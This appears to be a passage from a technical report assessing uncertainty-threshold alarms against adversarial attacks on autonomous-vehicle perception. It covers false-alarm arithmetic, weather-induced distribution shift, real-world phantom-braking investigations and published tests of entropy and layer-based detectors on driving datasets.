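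Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, combine this criterion with conformal prediction. For each input, they build a set of possible labels containing every label y whose −log p(y) is at or below a first threshold. If the threshold is 3, the set contains every label with a probability of at least about 5%. For clean data that resemble the calibration set, the set includes the true label at least at the guaranteed rate, which is 90% in their tests. A second threshold determines when the system abstains, and they choose it to maximise the gap between true-positive and false-positive rates on the calibration data.

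The conformal guarantee applies only to the label sets. It does not limit how often the system abstains on clean inputs, and therefore does not limit false alarms. The label sets alone are also not a reliable warning of attack. With a threshold of 3, the clean stop sign from the earlier example gets the set "stop, yield", while the strong attack gets only "yield" and so looks less ambiguous.

Kumar and colleagues tested the scheme on two general photograph collections and on three-dimensional object models. They simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur, but no attacks. On ImageNet, the larger photograph collection, the system abstained on about half of the inputs under mild disturbance and on up to 63.4% under heavier disturbance. A vehicle could hardly act on that many abstentions. On the smaller collection, heavy motion blur reduced the share of prediction sets containing the true label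 from 92.3% to 77.2%, below the 90% the scheme is meant to guarantee.

### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a table of results produces many false alarms on the road. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds on average.

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Average time between them | Fewest calibration frames |
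|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 2 seconds | 19 |
| 1% | 360 | 10 seconds | 99 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 100 seconds | 999 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 2.8 hours | 99,999 |
| 0.000028% | 0.01 | 100 hours | about 3.6 million |

The last row, one false alarm per 100 hours, is a rate of about 2.8 in 10 million. That might be a tolerable target for one car, but a fleet of 700,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would have 7,000 false alarms a day.

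The last column follows from the conformal rule. If n is smaller than 1/α − 1, then k exceeds n and no calibration score is high enough to serve as τ. At 10 frames a second, 3.6 million frames are 100 hours of driving. This makes sense, because measuring an event that happens once in 100 hours takes at least that much driving.

Even this minimum gives a poor estimate, because τ is the highest score in the calibration set and so depends on a single frame. The true rate would exceed the target in about 37% of cases and would be more than three times as high in about 5%. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the target takes around 100 times as much data, or 10,000 hours. These totals assume comparable, independent frames, so real recordings would have to be longer. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration points enough for most purposes, but their example has an error rate of 10%.

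An alarm that checks each object separately makes more decisions. With 20 objects in view, it makes 720,000 an hour, so the tolerable false-alarm rate per decision is 20 times lower.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the alarm detects 90% of attacked frames and flags 5% of clean ones, and one frame in 100,000 is attacked. Ten million frames then contain 100 attacked frames, of which the alarm flags 90. It also flags 499,995 of the 9,999,900 clean frames. The share of alarms that are real is

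90 / (90 + 499,995) ≈ 0.018%

or about one in 5,600. One attacked frame in 100,000 is one every 2.8 hours, which is probably far more than any ordinary driver will ever meet, so the real share would be lower still.

A better detection rate barely changes this result. If the alarm caught every attacked frame, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 0.020%. Reducing false alarms has much more effect. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

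Whether the alarm is still worthwhile depends on what it triggers. Let π be the share of attacked frames, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Let B be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and C the harm it causes when the alarm is false. Acting on the alarm reduces harm overall only if

π · D · B > (1 − π) · F · C

With the numbers above, B has to be about 5,600 times as large as C. Preventing a crash may well justify 5,600 brief, gentle reductions in speed, but not 5,600 emergency stops on a motorway.

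### Requiring three flagged frames in a row

An obvious remedy is to wait until the alarm condition holds for three frames in succession. If frames were independent, a 5% rate per frame would become

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

and the 1,800 false alarms an hour would shrink to about 4.5. The chance of catching an attack in three given frames would fall from 90% per frame to 73%, but an attack that lasts for 20 frames offers many chances.

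Consecutive frames are not independent, though. A car travelling at 36 km/h moves one metre between frames, so a shadow or reflection that raises the network's uncertainty in one frame will usually still be there in the next. Suppose a flagged clean frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another flagged one. The overall rate per frame is still 5%, but the chance that three consecutive frames are all flagged becomes 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%. The rule then raises a false alarm on 1,152 frames an hour, grouped into about 230 separate episodes.

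Attacked frames are correlated too. A patch that doesn't trigger the alarm in one frame probably won't trigger it in the next, so 20 frames give fewer than 20 independent chances to detect it. Waiting for two extra frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. The rule also misses any attack that needs only one frame, such as a false sign that the car then stores.

### Two tests on driving systems

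Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) show in *Centaur* how much the choice of τ can matter in driving. Their base planner scores 8,192 possible paths for the next four seconds and picks the best. To measure uncertainty, they sort 100 candidate paths into five groups and compute the entropy across the groups, which ranges from 0 to about 1.6. One version groups paths with similar predicted outcomes. The alarm should sound when the chosen path would get a total score of zero, for example because the car would cause a collision or leave the road. These planning failures occur on ordinary recorded scenes without any attack.

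| τ | Failures detected | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 61.9% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 73.3% | 62.4% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 72.2% | 26% |
| 1.1 | 41.7% | 73.2% | 21% |
| 1.4 | 10.9% | 82.5% | 4% |

The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the other two columns and the share of failures, which was 15.6%. Raising τ from 0.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy by about 20 points but eliminated most of the detections. An alarm that never sounds would be 84.4% accurate, better than any threshold in the table. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare, and it would be even more misleading for attacks, since an alarm that never sounds would be 99.999% accurate if one frame in 100,000 were attacked.

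No threshold in the table would make a usable alarm. At τ = 1.4, the alarm misses nine failures in ten, and its false-alarm rate is close to 5%, which produces a false alarm every two seconds. The alarm would probably go off less often in ordinary driving, because the benchmark favours scenes in which the car's behaviour changes.

An earlier study, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), had much better results in a simpler setting. It used a closed-loop simulator, in which the network's steering moves the car and so determines the next camera image. The study measured uncertainty as the variance of the steering angle across dropout runs or across the networks of an ensemble. The car drove at 30 mph on a track without traffic, and leaving the track counted as a failure. The test included 265 failures,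 caused by bad weather or by deliberately faulty networks.

To set the threshold τ, they drove in sunny weather and recorded the highest score in each time window. They fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to these maxima and set τ at a quantile of the curve, trying values from 95% to 99.999%. With one-second windows, the 95% quantile implies 180 false alarms an hour in sunny weather, and the 99.999% quantile implies one every 28 hours.

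The conformal rule would need at least 99,999 clean windows to support the strictest setting. A fitted curve can give a threshold after a lap or two, but this assumes that the rarest scores follow the same curve as the common ones. If extreme scores occur more often than the curve predicts, there will be more false alarms than predicted.

| Method | Quantile used | Alarms followed by a failure | Failures detected |
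|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 99.9% | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 99.9% | 96% | 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 99% | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 99% | 60% | 79% |

The figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure. SelfOracle is an older method that raises the alarm when an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image badly. The ensemble of five networks was clearly better than dropout and faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per image against 13.6. It still detected 84% of failures three seconds ahead.

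Grewal and colleagues report each method at the quantile that worked best on the evaluation data, so the table makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. This probably matters less for the ensembles, which did well at every quantile, than for dropout, which got worse at the stricter ones. The high share of useful alarms also depends on the test containing many failures. In extreme weather, only 42% of the small ensemble's alarms preceded a failure, and on ordinary roads the share would be much lower.

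Their main measure, the F₃ score, gives far more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. A detector that catches every failure still scores 0.77 out of 1 when three out of four of its alarms are false. The researchers argue for this weighting because a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable in a simulator with no car behind, but less so in traffic, where braking for a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

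### What the alarm triggers

On a public road, the harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. The best evidence comes from investigations by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, into cars that braked for no apparent reason. None of these cases is known to involve an uncertainty alarm, so they show the harm an unnecessary response can do but not how often a threshold would cause one.

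Slowing down appears to be the mildest response. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars after about 25,900 reports. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the system. NHTSA found no collisions and considered the demonstrated hazard low, although it did not rule out a safety defect.

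Some of this braking was firm. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 0.15 g, which marks the onset of braking in the US standard for automatic emergency braking (eCFR). Losing 20 mph in two seconds is about 0.46 g.

Harder braking has had worse results. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that hard braking in a fleet of only 258 automated vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox acknowledged in its recall that its software may have been overcautious or wrongly expected a collision, and changed it.

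Lorries are heavy and need long distances to stop. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the maker of about 250,000 Daimler lorries said the vast majority of false activations were very short and reduced speed by 5 mph. The agency nevertheless counted 24 crash reports. It has also investigated several Honda models, and lists complaints about the CR-V and Accord and reports about the Insight and Passport.

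| Vehicles | Reports or complaints | Alleging a crash | Injuries and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | about 25,900 | 0 | none |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | 31 | 50 complaints alleging injury |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 8 people injured |
| Daimler lorries | 347 | 24 | 13 reports of injury, 1 of a death |

The rows cannot be compared as accident rates because the counts come from different mixes of owners' complaints and manufacturers' records, and many are allegations. They do show that unnecessary braking can cause serious harm and that a low number of complaints does not indicate safety. In July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) announced new collision-braking software for older Accords and CR-Vs. A related Honda notice describes changes to when and how strongly the car slows.

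Stopping altogether creates a different risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* examines two fatal crashes in which Ford cars with hands-free assistance ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. A car that stops in its lane after a false alarm could be hit in the same way.

The Ford crashes also suggest that handing control back to the driver may not prevent a collision. The assistance system requires drivers to watch the road, so they were already responsible for doing so, and the collisions happened anyway. A driver who receives thousands of false requests to take over for every real one will probably learn to ignore them. At 30 mph, a three-second warning leaves the driver about 40 metres to look up, understand the problem and act.

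The planner tests by Sima and colleagues give some idea of how frequent alarms affect a journey. When the uncertainty exceeded τ, a fallback replaced the planned path with the nearest of 20 paths that had scored well on average. The share of paths without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to 99.7%, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 10.4 out of 100. The size of that fall is doubtful, because uncertainty exceeds τ = 0.8 in only about a third of frames, and stopping in all of them should leave average progress above 50. Still, all four uncertainty measures produced the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that such a fallback would rely too heavily on human intervention to be practical.

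Ignoring the suspect sensor avoids sudden braking if another sensor can do its job. A car that ignores its camera after a false alarm can still locate other vehicles by lidar, but it cannot read a traffic light. A car with fewer sensors may also make more mistakes. Some of the Tesla complaints and field data coincided with the company's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, although this does not establish the cause. An attacker could also trigger the alarm with a pattern that merely looks strange, to make the car ignore a working sensor.

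## Fog, distance and unfamiliar scenes as causes of false alarms

Developers choose the threshold τ from the uncertainty scores of clean frames recorded on particular roads in particular weather. Fog lowers contrast, and a distant car returns only a few laser points, so a network is often less sure of what it detects even when nobody has tampered with the input. If clean scores rise and τ stays the same, more clean frames set off the alarm. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the calibration data and the conditions of use.

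The sketch below shows an invented case in which fog raises every score by 0.06. The numbers are frames out of 100, and each square stands for about three frames.

```
Score        Clear weather         Fog
0.12–0.18    ■■            5                     0
0.18–0.24    ■■■■■        16       ■■            5
0.24–0.30    ■■■■■■■■■■   29       ■■■■■        16
0.30–0.36    ■■■■■■■■■■   29       ■■■■■■■■■■   29
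0.36–0.42    ■■■■■        16       ■■■■■■■■■■   29
- - - - - - - - - - -  τ = 0.42  - - - - - - - - -
0.42–0.48    ■■            5       ■■■■■        16
0.48–0.54                  0       ■■            5
```

The same threshold, τ = 0.42, flags 5% of clean frames in clear weather and 21% in fog. At 10 frames a second, that raises false alarms from 1,800 to 7,560 an hour. The conformal guarantee does not cover this change in weather. Raising τ to 0.48 brings the rate in fog back to 5%, but the alarm then misses every attack that scores between 0.42 and 0.48.

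If fog hides a sign completely, the detector produces no bounding box to score, so the false-alarm rate may look acceptable even though the car is missing signs.

### A lidar threshold moved to new conditions

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, chose an uncertainty threshold for a lidar car detector under one condition and used it unchanged under another. They did this in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector.

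Each detector was an ensemble of four networks, and a box counted only if at least three of them contributed to it. One uncertainty score measured how poorly their boxes overlapped:

uₛ = 1 − average overlap between pairs of boxes

The overlap of two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not touch. The other score used the networks' confidence that a car was there:

uₑ = 1 − average confidence

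A network that finds nothing counts as a confidence of 0. If three networks report a car with confidence 0.8 and the fourth reports nothing, the average confidence is 0.6 and uₑ is 0.4.

The recordings contain no attacks, and the threshold is used to remove wrong boxes. The software drops any box that scores above τ before it reaches the route planner. Patel and Jung measure the result by the false acceptance proportion, which is the share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones in each frame, averaged over all frames. This is not a false-alarm rate. The closest thing to a false alarm in this study is a correct box that the threshold rejects, because a real car is then missing from the planner's input.

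They set a limit on the false acceptance proportion and checked whether the threshold still met it after the move. With a limit of 1%, the threshold clearly failed in all five random divisions of the data only when they moved the overlap threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. It also failed in one of five divisions after a move from near to far cars on KITTI, and in three of five after a move from far to near on nuScenes. With a looser limit of 10%, the threshold failed in at least four of five divisions for at least one of the scores after moves to far cars and to rain. It met the 10% limit every time after moves in the opposite directions, to near cars and to clear weather.

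Transferred thresholds therefore seem to meet the 1% limit fairly well in new conditions, but only because they were so strict. Where a transferred threshold met the limit, it removed so many correct detections of real cars that the planner received at most 29% of them. Thresholds chosen in the condition where they were used did little better, with a median of at most 33%, so most of this loss comes from the strict limit and not from transferring the threshold.

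| Move | Wrong boxes among all boxes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

In this table, the AUROC compares wrong boxes with correct ones. It fell with distance, but it did not reveal the failures in rain or on a different dataset. In rain, it stayed about the same while the false acceptance proportion rose from 9% to 17%, with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit. Wrong boxes were more common in the rain recordings and spread differently over the frames. The AUROC was higher on KITTI than on nuScenes, but overlap scores were generally lower on KITTI, so the threshold from nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes there, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

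AUROC does not reflect such changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.06 to every score, clean and attacked, quadruples the false-alarm rate, as in the fog sketch, but leaves AUROC unchanged. A high AUROC in every kind of weather is therefore no evidence that one threshold works in all weather.

These results treat each frame as an independent piece of evidence, which neighbouring frames are not. If no errors at all occur, showing that a limit α holds with error probability δ takes at least

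n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent recordings. With the error probabilities that Patel and Jung chose, a 1% limit needs 299 recordings to select the threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150, of which 24 are rainy daytime scenes. When they counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of 240 results were conclusive, compared with 168 before. All five were successes at the 10% limit.

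The failures are therefore plausible, but the stricter count does not establish them. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. The size of the losses may be specific to these detectors, since the nuScenes detector found only about 40% of the labelled cars.

### Thresholds for fog and night

Camera detectors discard boxes below a confidence cut-off, which creates a similar problem. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took a standard YOLO detector and chose the cut-off so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. With one cut-off for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate cut-offs for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, but left 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

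The detector did much worse in darkness, missing 28 to 36% of objects at night when the threshold had been chosen on clear days. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20% or less, but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Taylor and colleagues call these "false alarms", though they are detector errors, not alarms about an attack. A planner could hardly use an image with 100 false objects in it, so choosing a threshold for the right condition does not make up for the detector's poor performance in the dark.

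The software also has to identify the current conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators failed to isolate fog. When they weighed missed objects against false boxes at a fixed ratio, separate thresholds for each weather condition gave no real gain over a single one.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) adjusts the threshold to how degraded the image is and measures the benefit by the F₁ score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct. Adapting the threshold improved F₁ by 0.043 under random noise and by 0.066 under blur, but lowered it by 0.003 in fog, where the adapted threshold was too low and the extra false boxes outweighed the extra objects found. When fog was missing from the monitor's training data, the loss doubled to 0.006. Both losses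 are small, but fog is one of the conditions where a driver would most want the adjustment to work.

An alarm for a newer kind of driving model, which outputs written reasoning along with a planned path, also did worse in heavy fog. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), the alarm sounds if adding fog to an image changes the written reasoning, and it is meant to catch cases in which the path moves by more than 5 metres. From light to heavy fog, the false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2% and the detection rate fell from 76.5% to 60.0%. The alarm can't run in a car in this form because it needs the same image without fog for comparison.

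### A detector that compares layers

Developers could also look for a score that reacts to attacks but not to harmless changes. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A Few Large Shifts*, based on features from the network's internal layers. When they compared attacked images with their originals, the difference between the features often grew sharply at one or a few layers instead of building up evenly.

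A car has no clean version of the image to compare with, so the detector relies on two tests. In the recovery test, small extra networks trained on clean images reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an adversarial input. In the output test, the detector slightly transforms the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the change in the features.

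The detector converts both results to a scale on which clean images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is the recovery result and l the output result on this scale, the score is

s = r² + l²

An image with r = 2 and l = 1 scores 5, and so does one with r = −2 and l = 1. Because of the squaring, unusually low results also raise the score, which could help detect strong attacks that look more certain than clean images.

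Yun and colleagues tested the detector on general photographs, not driving data. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 99.3% of images attacked by projected gradient descent and 84.8% of those attacked by the single-step gradient method. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. The attacker did not try to evade the detector in these tests.

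They then added random noise to clean images and kept only the images for which the network's prediction stayed the same. They set the thresholds using images without noise.

| False-alarm rate without noise | Noise 4/255 | Noise 8/255 | Noise 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93% | 1.05% | 12.38% |
| 5% | 4.77% | 4.46% | 17.51% |
| 10% | 9.27% | 8.04% | 22.16% |

The detector passes this test well for noise up to 8/255. Random noise and an attack of the same size affect the score very differently, so the score doesn't just measure how much the pixels have changed. At 32/255 the false-alarm rate rises a lot. The increase is proportionally largest at the strictest threshold, where the rate is about 12 times the intended one. A road alarm would need a threshold far stricter than 1%, so this kind of shift would probably multiply its false alarms even more.

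Some other harmless changes caused more false alarms. With the 5% threshold, the detector flagged 78.8% of clean images after pixelation and 35.0% after stronger random noise. Blur raised the rate to 6.5%, while changes in brightness and contrast had almost no effect, at 5.2% and 4.7%. When Yun and colleagues chose a new threshold for each change, using images altered in the same way, all five rates were between 4.5% and 5.4%. This comparison covers only clean images, so it doesn't show how many attacks the new thresholds would miss.

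Another experiment tested a variant of the detector that compares each image with its clean original, and averaged the results over 12 combinations of dataset and network. With a threshold calibrated only on images with random noise, the variant falsely flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three changes together brought the false alarm rate for each to between 4.3% and 5.6%, and the variant detected 88.4% of attacks. Thresholds calibrated on cropping or mirroring alone detected 96 to 98% of attacks, but falsely flagged more than a fifth of the images with the other changes. Calibrating on more kinds of clean image seems to be necessary, but in this test it let more attacks through.

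*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a different detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. It supports this with an AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 96.4% on small photographs with random noise. The benchmark it draws on also contains fog, snow, frost and blur, but the reported result covers only noise. Success with noise is weak evidence about fog, because Yun and colleagues' results vary greatly between kinds of change.

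### Altered signs, glare and fog

In the NIST study *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) put altered signs and bad weather into the same driving simulator. A car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five object detectors looked for it. The researchers set confidences below 0.20 to zero, then took the mean and standard deviation of the five values. They required a mean of at least 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a dry road.

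They ran 972 scenarios in one set of experiments and 1,056 in another, with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. These are six of the cases they describe in detail:

| Stop sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Reliably above 0.75 from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | Low sun and glare | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | Fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
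| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear day | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Daytime rain | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind a tree | Heavy rain, fog and low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |

An alarm that sounds when the mean is below 0.75 at the stopping distance would sound in all six cases. It would correctly warn that the car may not stop in time, but as an attack detector it would give a false alarm in the three cases where an ordinary object hid part of the sign. No other cut-off would separate the attacks from the ordinary obstructions, because the mean for the altered sign on a clear day, 0.40, is between those for the sign behind the ambulance and the sign behind the tree.

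Disagreement between the models does not reliably indicate an altered sign. It was high in many of these cases whether or not someone had altered the sign, and it sometimes disappeared when detection failed. About 31.5 metres from the altered sign on the clear day, the mean dropped to 0.15 and the spread narrowed because the models agreed that there was probably no sign. In a test on a real road at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of an ordinary stop sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five models missed the sign and the spread was close to zero. A threshold on disagreement would have missed both the altered sign and the partly hidden one.

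The alterations do not appear to be optimised attacks. The three altered signs in the table had a different contrast, texture and colour, and the graffiti and patches used elsewhere in the study came from earlier publications. Vassilev and colleagues describe no search for the pattern that would best fool their five models. Their results are better evidence about vandalised signs than about a determined attacker, who might be able to make all five models give the same wrong answer.

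The six cases are also failures picked from a much larger set of runs, many of which went well. They show that altered and unaltered signs can produce similar scores, but not how often they do. The table may understate the danger in rain, because the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance for every run, although their own formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt.

A classifier trained to recognize the causes of alarms could provide more information than a single uncertainty score. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector that looks at the current and previous camera images and labels them as benign or as one of three known attacks. It can only identify causes it has labels for, and it has none for fog. The study also considers treating attacked images as unusual ones, without learning what particular attacks look like. That could catch new attacks, but it could also flag fog as an attack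 if the training images are clear.

### When caution is enough

One reply is that a car unsure of the distance to the car ahead should leave a larger gap, whether the reason is rain or an attack. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, built a cruise control on this principle. Three networks estimated the distance from two camera images, each with its own uncertainty, and conformal prediction turned the combined estimate μ and uncertainty σ into a range:

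μ − qσ to μ + qσ

The constant q comes from the calibration data. With μ = 30 metres, σ = 1 and q = 2, the range is 28 to 32 metres. If σ rises to 4, the range widens to 22 to 38 metres, and the controller must allow for the car ahead being only 22 metres away. If no acceleration is safe, the controller brakes as hard as its settings permit.

Li and colleagues trained and calibrated the system in a simulator, at noon in clear weather. The ranges widened in heavy rain, at night and under a single-step pixel attack, and stronger attacks widened them more. The controller responds to the width of the range in the same way whatever the cause. The conformal guarantee does not hold for the changed weather and lighting or for the attack. The attack was not designed to keep the range narrow. An attack that did so while shifting μ could make the car follow too closely without triggering extra caution.

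A car that slows down for every alarm could also end up driving slowly for a whole journey if fog lasts that long. That may be right in dense fog, but the alarm then adds little protection against an attack because the car is already responding to the weather, and an attacker could wait for fog.

The argument fails altogether when the response depends on what caused the uncertainty. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is attacked and the alarm catches 90% of attacked frames in any weather. With the false-alarm rates from the fog sketch, about one alarm in 56 comes from an attack in clear weather, and about one in 234 in fog. An investigator looking at a crash in fog could therefore conclude very little from a logged alarm. They would need the original images, and preferably the sign itself, to find out whether someone had altered it.

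Fog can also make the alarms that vehicles share with each other misleading. Ten cars in the same fog may all raise an alarm at the same place, and a car that received these alarms and counted them as independent would have convincing but false evidence of an attack. It would at least need to know how often clean frames trigger the alarm in those conditions.

Excluding a sender is even riskier. An honest car in dense fog may send uncertain detections, and excluding it deprives other cars of those detections when they can see least. A malicious sender can stay in the group by reporting a false object with high confidence. An attacker might also get honest cars excluded by triggering their alarms.

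Adjusting the threshold τ to the weather would reduce false alarms, but attackers could exploit the adjustment. If the software raises τ whenever it detects fog, an attacker who can fake signs of fog can make the alarm less sensitive before starting the main attack.

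## Tests on segmented street scenes

The most direct tests of an entropy threshold on driving images come from two studies of semantic segmentation. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) introduced the method, and Maag and colleagues tested it a year later on newer networks and more attacks. In both, a detector had to tell attacked images from clean ones using only the class probabilities the network gives each pixel. The attacker had full access to the network but did not try to keep the network's uncertainty low.

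### Networks, attacks and detectors

The street scenes come from Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images from 18 German towns and 500 validation images from three towns. The 2024 study used five networks. PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+ are convolutional networks, which build a description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. SETR and SegFormer are transformers, in which distant parts of the image can influence each other directly. On clean images, the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes, was 77% to 82%.

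Maag and colleagues attacked these networks in 22 ways. Twelve are versions of the fast gradient sign method. They use a budget ε of 4, 8 or 16, take either one step or several (5, 10 or 20, depending on the budget), and aim for either any wrong label or the class with the lowest predicted probability. Six more use projected gradient descent or one of two attacks built for segmentation, ALMA prox and Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). Each of these three methods aims for either any wrong labels or the labels of a different Cityscapes image.

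Two other versions of DAG make the network label all cars or all pedestrians as road. The last two attacks add universal noise, a fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance and applies to every image. One pattern makes the network output a fixed street scene, and the other makes it leave pedestrians out of the labels.

The simplest of the five detectors flagged an image when its mean entropy crossed a threshold. Two others described each image by 22 numbers: the means of the entropy, the variation ratio and the probability margin, and the average probability of each of the 19 classes. They learned the region that clean images occupy and flagged anything outside it. A logistic regression used the same 22 numbers but also learned from attacked images. The fifth detector, a small neural network, received the entropy of every pixel instead of the averages.

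The two detectors trained on attacked images were given only one type of attack, a single-step attack towards the least likely class with ε = 2. This is a sensible way to test whether a detector can handle attacks its developers did not foresee. However, three of the 22 test attacks are the same attack with a larger ε, so the training and test attacks are not completely separate.

### Results by attack

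These are the results for DeepLabv3+, the network that the 2024 study describes in most detail:

| Attack | Effect on the predicted labels | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, any wrong label | more wrong pixels as ε rises | better as ε rises |
| Single-step, least likely class | larger changes in uncertainty | better than for any wrong label |
| Iterative, any wrong label | a few large regions, often with low uncertainty | poor |
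| Another scene, by projected gradient descent or universal noise | large areas match the other scene with low uncertainty | weaker than in the next row |
| Another scene, by ALMA prox or DAG | matches the other scene, with high uncertainty in places | stronger |
| Cars or pedestrians deleted | most labels unchanged | AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00 |

The entropy threshold alone did well against many of these attacks, although the two detectors trained on attacked images often did best. These results are consistent with the threshold working better when an attack leaves the network uncertain about part of the image than when the network confidently predicts a wrong scene.

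In the 2023 study, the logistic regression detected universal noise that deletes pedestrians with an accuracy of 96.89%, which is surprisingly high for an attack that has to change only a small part of the labels. But this noise could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 out of 255, more than six times the smallest limit in the other tests. It raised the share of mislabeled pixels from 6.84% on clean images to about 15%. Pedestrians seldom fill that much of a street scene, so the noise probably caused errors in other areas too and was easier to detect as a result. A weaker attack that affects only the pedestrians might be harder to catch.

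An AUROC at the lower end of that range would also be much less useful than it sounds. If clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch about a third of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Only the 2023 study included a printed-style patch, and it added the patch to the image digitally. Maag and Fischer tried the patch on two networks and found that detection was worse on the network where the patch did less damage. The share of wrong pixels differed by 36 percentage points between the networks. The patch was designed to cause errors far beyond the area it covers, which should help a detector that averages over the whole image. A patch that only hides the stop sign next to it would change the average much less.

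### Large errors with low entropy

The detectors failed most clearly on untargeted iterative attacks, which are among the most damaging attacks in both studies. The researchers inspected the attacked images and found that the network had divided the scene into only a few classes and was often confident across large connected regions.

The entropy maps show why the average does not rise. In a clean street scene, entropy is typically high along the edges of objects. After this attack, it is low everywhere except at the boundaries between regions. In an invented example, a clean scene has an entropy of 0.5 along edges that cover 10% of the image and 0.05 elsewhere, for a mean of 0.095. If the attack merges the scene into a few big regions, the edges might still have an entropy of 0.5 but cover only 4% of the image, with an entropy of 0.03 elsewhere. The mean would fall to about 0.049, so a detector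 that flags high mean entropy would miss the attack.

Maag and Fischer also ran tests on Pascal VOC, a collection of general photographs of people, animals, vehicles and indoor objects. The untargeted iterative attacks made DeepLabv3+ mislabel 57% to 81% of pixels, compared with 3% on clean photographs. Despite these errors, the detectors again did comparatively badly.

Maag and Fischer point out that an unusually low average can also reveal this attack. A developer could therefore flag images whose average falls above or below the normal range. Keeping total false alarms at 5% would require a higher upper threshold, perhaps with 2.5% of clean images above it and 2.5% below the lower one. The alarm would then miss some attacks that raise entropy only slightly.

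The two detectors trained only on clean images can already respond to values that are too low, but they still performed poorly on Cityscapes. The logistic regression is further limited because it gives each of its 22 input numbers a single weight. If high entropy was a sign of attack in its training data, it will tend to count low entropy as evidence that an image is clean.

### Weaker detection on transformers

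Detection was better on PIDNet than on DeepLabv3+, and worse on the two transformers. Maag and colleagues link this to how much the attacks changed each model's predictions. PIDNet was easier to fool, while the transformers often resisted the attacks, which left a smaller change to detect.

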